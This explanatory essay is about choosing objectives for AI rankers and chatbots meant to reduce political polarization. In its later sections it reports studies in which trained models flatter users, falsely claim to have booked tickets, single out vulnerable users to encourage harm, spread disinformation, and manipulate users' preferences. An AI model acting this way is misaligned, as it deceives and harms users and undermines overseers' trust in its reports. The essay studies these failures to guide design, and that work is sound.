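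*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes a worse guide once people use it as a target. One reason is that selecting only the highest-scoring items favors those the measure overrates. Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 posts for how constructive they are. It gives 0.8 to the 100 constructive posts and low scores to 99% of the others, but it misses the sarcasm in 99 hostile posts and gives them 0.9. A ranker that shows the 100 highest-scoring posts will show 99 hostile ones, even though the classifier is right about 99% of all posts.

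*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas et al., 2024) warns that people may adapt to a platform that rewards curiosity and compassion by writing sarcastic comments full of ironic curiosity. If this raised the hostile post's bridging score from 0.1 to 0.5, the post would score 0.15 overall at λ = 0.1 and rank first again. The higher bridging score adds 0.04 points at λ = 0.1 but 0.2 points at λ = 0.5, so a platform that rewards bridging more heavily also gives people more reason to fake it.

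### Objectives that score posts

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, turned hostility into a score using the eight antidemocratic attitudes that Piccardi and colleagues later used on X. A rater judges how strongly a post would promote each attitude, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (strongly), and adds up the ratings:

score = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈

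The total runs from 8 to 24, and the ranker puts posts with the lowest totals first. Two researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts by hand. The language model GPT-4 then rated posts using the same instructions, and its totals correlated with theirs at 0.75.

In the final experiment, 558 Democrats and Republicans spent about five minutes reading political posts. Those whose feed followed GPT-4's ratings felt about 5.5 degrees warmer toward the other party than those whose feed put the most engaging posts first, and the two groups read for about the same amount of time.

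The best argument for this objective is that people can check it. Anyone can see a demoted post's ratings and dispute them, and the ranker's objective doesn't depend on the reader's attitudes. But in an earlier experiment by Jia and colleagues, a chronological feed reduced animosity by about as much as demoting posts did. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from dropping engagement ranking in a feed that contained only political posts. The experiment also found no effect on support for undemocratic practices.

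Ranking posts by the sum of their scores on eight attitudes can put them in the wrong order. A post that insults the other party and slants the facts might score 3 on two attitudes and 1 on the other six, for a total of 12. A calmly worded case for political violence might score 3 on one attitude and 1 on the other seven, for a total of 10. Because lower totals rank higher, it would appear above the insulting post. A platform could fix this by demoting any post that scores 3 for violence or undemocratic practices, whatever its total.

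That fix would depend on ratings that were difficult for GPT-4. It did worst on support for undemocratic practices and support for undemocratic candidates, which were absent from 99% of the test posts. Newer models are probably better at this, but evaluators have few examples to check when a category is rare. Jia and colleagues share the concern that such a ranker would demote justified anger.

The effect also depends on how a platform applies the score. When the researchers blurred antidemocratic posts behind content warnings instead of ranking them lower, conservatives became more hostile to the other party than they were with the engagement feed. A platform could publish its ranking rule without putting a warning on every post.

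A ranker can avoid defining hostility by rewarding diverse approval:

score = the lower of Democrats' approval and Republicans' approval

The best argument for this rule is that users decide what counts as good. It may also not reduce engagement. Goldberg and colleagues report that in 2021 Facebook began to favor comments that got positive reactions from dissimilar users. In internal experiments, views of bullying comments fell and total comment views rose by 0.69%. Facebook judged similarity from people's social networks and past activity, so it did not need to record their politics.

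As with Community Notes, however, a similarity measure can separate users by an irrelevant difference. Goldberg and colleagues point out that software may treat two users as different because one posts about beekeeping and the other about Polish cinema. Even with the right groups, the rule favors bland posts and hides those that one side strongly dislikes.

### Objectives that score people

Goldberg and colleagues distinguish the signals a system uses to choose content from the measures of whether those choices helped. Engineers who reward a system for changing people's survey answers use the same measure for both purposes. Surveys are too slow and scarce to train a ranking system directly, but a platform can train a model to predict people's answers from what they saw, and then choose content to optimize the predicted answers. Many platforms already do this with other survey questions.

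For the thermometer gap, the rule would be:

reward = rating of the other party − rating of one's own party

The best argument for this objective is that it is direct. The system can learn which posts reduce hostility, so nobody has to guess. That directness also means the system is rewarded for anything that changes people's answers. It could hide political news, show people embarrassing stories about their own party, or flatter them until they felt friendlier toward everyone. Rewarding only warmth toward the other party would remove the incentive to show the embarrassing stories, but not the incentives to hide news or flatter people.

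An objective for false beliefs would reward accuracy:

error = average distance between the share people guess and the true share

One possible objective is to reduce errors in people's beliefs about the other party. Democrats, for instance, overestimate the share of Republicans who earn over $250,000 by 42 percentage points. The best argument for this objective is that it is fully met once people's beliefs are accurate, whereas a system could always try to make people feel a little warmer toward the other party.

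If an AI system is rewarded for making people's beliefs about their political opponents more accurate, the likely failure is selective honesty, because somebody has to choose which questions to measure. Questions that covered only flattering facts would reward a one-sided picture. A fair set would include unflattering facts, and learning those could make people more hostile. For example, if people underestimated their opponents' support for some undemocratic practice, the system should raise their estimate. A company that cared only about lowering hostility would be tempted to drop that question.

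A system could also try to reproduce what happens in a deliberative poll:

mismatch = sum over all proposals of (users' average shift − poll participants' average shift)²

This target is attractive because it comes from citizens who heard both sides instead of from a company. But the system would be set to move people in a particular direction before hearing their views. DeliberationBench warns that a system could match the poll results its benchmark uses without getting people to weigh the arguments. Matching the average shift in opinion also would not necessarily bring the parties closer together.

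### What systems learn from people's reactions

A chatbot trained to win users' approval can learn to flatter or deceive them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on approval from simulated users. When users asked about politics, the model learned to infer their opinions from their questions and agree strongly, however extreme the opinions were. In another setting, it falsely told users that it had booked their tickets, because they disliked hearing about errors.

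The model also learned to single out users who rewarded it for encouraging harmful behavior. In simulated conversations about personal problems, only 2% of users did so, but the model learned to identify them from hints in the conversation. It encouraged the harmful behavior with them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Adding ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests without greatly reducing the harmful behavior. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

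These users rewarded the chatbot for pleasing them, not for making them feel warmer toward their opponents. But a chatbot trained to increase warmth would have similar shortcuts. It could tell each Democrat that most Republicans secretly agree with her, and concentrate on people who believe whatever it tells them. The average change in warmth would not reveal this. If 98 people become one degree warmer and two become 20 degrees colder, the average still rises by 0.58 degrees.

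*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found a similar pattern when language models competed for simulated audiences. Models trained to win votes gained 4.9% in vote share, while their messages contained 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On simulated social media, engagement rose 7.5% and disinformation rose 188.6%. Real voters may be harder to fool than simulated ones, but they can't check everything they read either.

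A ranker can have an incentive to manipulate its users even if its designer tries to remove that incentive by making it consider only the next click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show how this can happen in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They trained several simulated news recommenders in parallel, and a separate procedure regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each recommender considered only the next click, but one that happened to make its users more predictable performed better later, so the procedure copied it. Users' interests drifted sooner, faster and further than without this selection.

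A platform that runs 20 rankers for months and keeps the one with the best survey results does much the same thing. It can select for manipulation even if no one puts attitudes into the formula. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the recommenders among different groups of users, so that none would benefit from changes it had caused in users. This worked in very simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

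Changes in users' behavior can also unintentionally affect rankers. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized field experiment on a content moderation campaign for a social cause. The campaign changed what users did, the platform's recommender learned from their new behavior, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. Adding a bridging score to an engagement ranker could have similar side effects, so a test of the score should run long enough for the ranker to adapt.

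### Following preferences that the system can change

Perhaps a system should simply give people what they would want after thinking about it. It could ask users now and then which posts they were glad to have seen, and rank by their answers:

score = value of the post according to the user's considered preferences

The best argument for this objective is that it respects the user by letting her decide how to feel about her opponents. The objective's obvious weakness is that some people, even on reflection, want to read attacks on the other party. Users' preferences can also change, sometimes under the system's influence, and it is unclear which ones should count.

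Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare two ways of adding up a person's satisfaction over time:

real-time total = sum of the value of each action by the person's preferences *at that moment*

initial total = sum of the value of each action by the person's preferences *at the start*

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who does not want them. The system loses 100 points the first time, but doing so turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so it gains 100 points each time after that. A system that maximizes the real-time total will convert him whenever it has at least three steps.

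Using people's initial preferences would protect Bob, but not someone who already believes in conspiracies. The system would keep reinforcing that person's belief even if he would otherwise have given it up. Likewise, a partisan who initially wants attacks on the other side would keep getting them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues examined eight rules for handling changing preferences. Each one either encouraged influence that people might not want or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing.

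A designer can instead penalize influence. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, start from the preferences people would have developed without the recommender. They measure how much of a feed's apparent success depends on having changed those preferences:

distance = value of the chosen items by the new preferences − their value by the preferences people would otherwise have had

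Suppose one feed's items are worth 10 to a user after the feed has changed her tastes, but would have been worth 6 if her tastes had stayed the same. A second feed's items are worth 8 either way. A ranker that maximizes only engagement picks the first feed. If the ranker also subtracts the difference between each feed's two values, the first feed scores 10 − 4 = 6 and the second scores 8, so it picks the second. In simulations, this kind of penalty reduced manipulation while users stayed engaged.

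Nobody can observe what someone's preferences would have been, so the researchers approximated them with a recommender that picks items at random. That baseline is doubtful for politics because a random selection of posts overrepresents whoever posts most. The penalty also applies to good changes, such as a partisan dropping a false belief after reading the news. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences, which still lets good arguments change them, from one rewarded for *preserving* preferences, which has an incentive to keep those arguments away.

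### Constraints that make an objective easier to defend

A more defensible system would combine a modest objective with limits that it may not trade away. For a ranker, the rule could look like this, with invented limits:

maximize engagement + λ × bridging, provided that

- the feed keeps at least 90% of the political posts it would otherwise show from accounts the user follows
- the share of acceptable posts wrongly demoted differs by no more than one percentage point between the parties

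No term in the formula refers to anyone's feelings or opinions. The platform would still survey people, but only to decide whether to keep the ranker. Its engineers should also test only a few versions, each chosen for a reason that concerns the content. Otherwise they could select for manipulation in the way Krueger and colleagues describe.

The limit on lost posts prevents the ranker from calming people by hiding politics, but the ranker could still replace a report about a budget with a trivial post about a politician. The platform should therefore also check what users know about the news.

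Chatbot developers have begun to publish tests of equal treatment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The test gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposing political sides, such as requests for an essay defending Democrats' health policy and an essay defending Republicans'. A grader judges whether the two answers are equally helpful and detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

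A chatbot could score highly by flattering Democrats and Republicans equally, or by writing equally vicious attacks on both, so a high score does not show that it reduces hostility or even that it is honest. The test also covers only single answers, while flattery can build up over a conversation. The grader is also a language model, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, when used as the grader, sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was neutral but ignored the request. A test for a depolarizing chatbot should therefore include long conversations and check whether it gives supporters of both parties the same facts.

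People need to review the cases that classifiers handle badly, especially rare ones such as veiled calls for violence. Users whose posts a ranker demotes should be able to appeal to reviewers who don't answer to the team that built it. Users should also be able to opt out of the ranking and stay on the platform. Their decisions to opt out are useful evidence, provided that the platform surveys both the users who opt out and those who don't.

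### Published rules and public input

AI developers' published rules mostly restrain political influence instead of directing it toward a goal. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms, and describe each side's views in a way that side would recognize. One character trait Anthropic has used in training describes Claude's role as informing people without pushing them to challenge their perspectives. The chatbot Walter instructed to move people toward the midpoint would violate that standard, but one that accurately explained the other party's beliefs would not. Anthropic's standards apply to its own platforms, and businesses that build on Claude can set their own.

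The first version of OpenAI's rules for its models, presented in *Introducing the Model Spec*, included the principle "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The second version includes the principle of seeking the truth together with the user. It also prohibits models from facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates firm rules from defaults that users can override. Giving people an objective estimate of what their opponents think fits these rules better than covertly trying to make people like their opponents.

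Publishing a rule lets outsiders check whether a system follows it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that the company's models followed the rules much better than its best system of the previous May, but still had considerable room for improvement. Publishing a rule also helps people who want to manipulate a ranking system. A platform could publish what it demotes, why, and how often it makes mistakes, and share some technical details only with independent auditors.

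Who should write the rules is still an open question. Goldberg and colleagues report that organizers sometimes combine online consultation tools such as Polis with citizens' assemblies, in which a smaller selected group meets to deliberate. A platform could use the online stage to collect examples of posts that people consider hostile or valuable, then ask a randomly selected assembly how much political content a ranker may remove and which mistakes are worse. Engineers would then look for a λ that fits the assembly's answers, since few people could usefully vote on λ itself.

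Goldberg and colleagues estimate that analyzing one online consultation in depth usually takes dozens of hours, and note that institutions often run a single experiment and stop. Language models can shorten the work, but they may invent opinions or represent minorities poorly. Simulated participants could fill gaps in the sample, but it would then be less clear that the result came from the public. The company should commit in advance to act on the result, and exclude basic rights from the vote so that a majority can't vote to silence a minority.

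### Ranking the six objectives

The table ranks the objectives by how reliably they would reduce polarization. The ratings are judgments, since no study has compared all six.

| Objective | Predictable direction | Lasting effect | Survives strong optimization | Hidden costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Show less hostile content | Fairly good | Unknown after the ranking stops | Fair | Moderate |
| 2. Correct false beliefs | Good for beliefs, less clear for hostility | Weak | Fairly good | Moderate |
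| 3. Reward diverse approval | Weak | Unknown | Fair | High on divisive subjects |
| 4. Follow considered preferences | Poor | Unknown | Poor if the system can shape preferences | Moderate |
| 5. Match deliberation | Good for average opinion only | Unknown | Poor | High |
| 6. Shrink the thermometer gap | Good at first | Weak | Very poor | High |

Showing less hostile content comes first because it has the best experimental support. Jia and colleagues found that it had an effect in a test feed, and Piccardi and colleagues found the same on X. If the rule covers only calls for violence, attacks on people's rights and similar posts, the ranker runs out of posts to demote, which limits the damage from optimizing too hard. Users can still disguise such posts, and a narrower rule is likely to reduce hostility less.

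Correcting false beliefs is almost as good an objective. In the megastudy, accurate survey data about opponents reduced support for undemocratic practices, although effects of that kind had mostly disappeared two weeks later. The *Challenging Stereotypes* ranker seemed to make some beliefs about opponents less accurate, but it chose surprising posts and did not score accuracy. A system that measured errors in those beliefs would at least have detected the problem.

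Diverse approval is harder to corrupt than a survey score if it uses real votes from people on both sides. It ranks third because it had the smallest estimated effect on polarization of the five rankers in the six-month feed trial, and because it works worst on the subjects that divide people most. Considered preferences have a stronger claim to legitimacy, but following them may not reduce hostility, since that depends on what users want. They are more useful as a limit on the other objectives, by giving users the right to turn a ranking off.

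Matching deliberation and shrinking the thermometer gap come last because both reward a system for changing people by whatever means work. Matching deliberation at least uses a target that informed citizens produced, unlike shrinking the thermometer gap. A platform that optimized the gap would also lose its best test of success, because once a system has learned to move the rating, evaluators can no longer take a better rating as evidence that people get along better.
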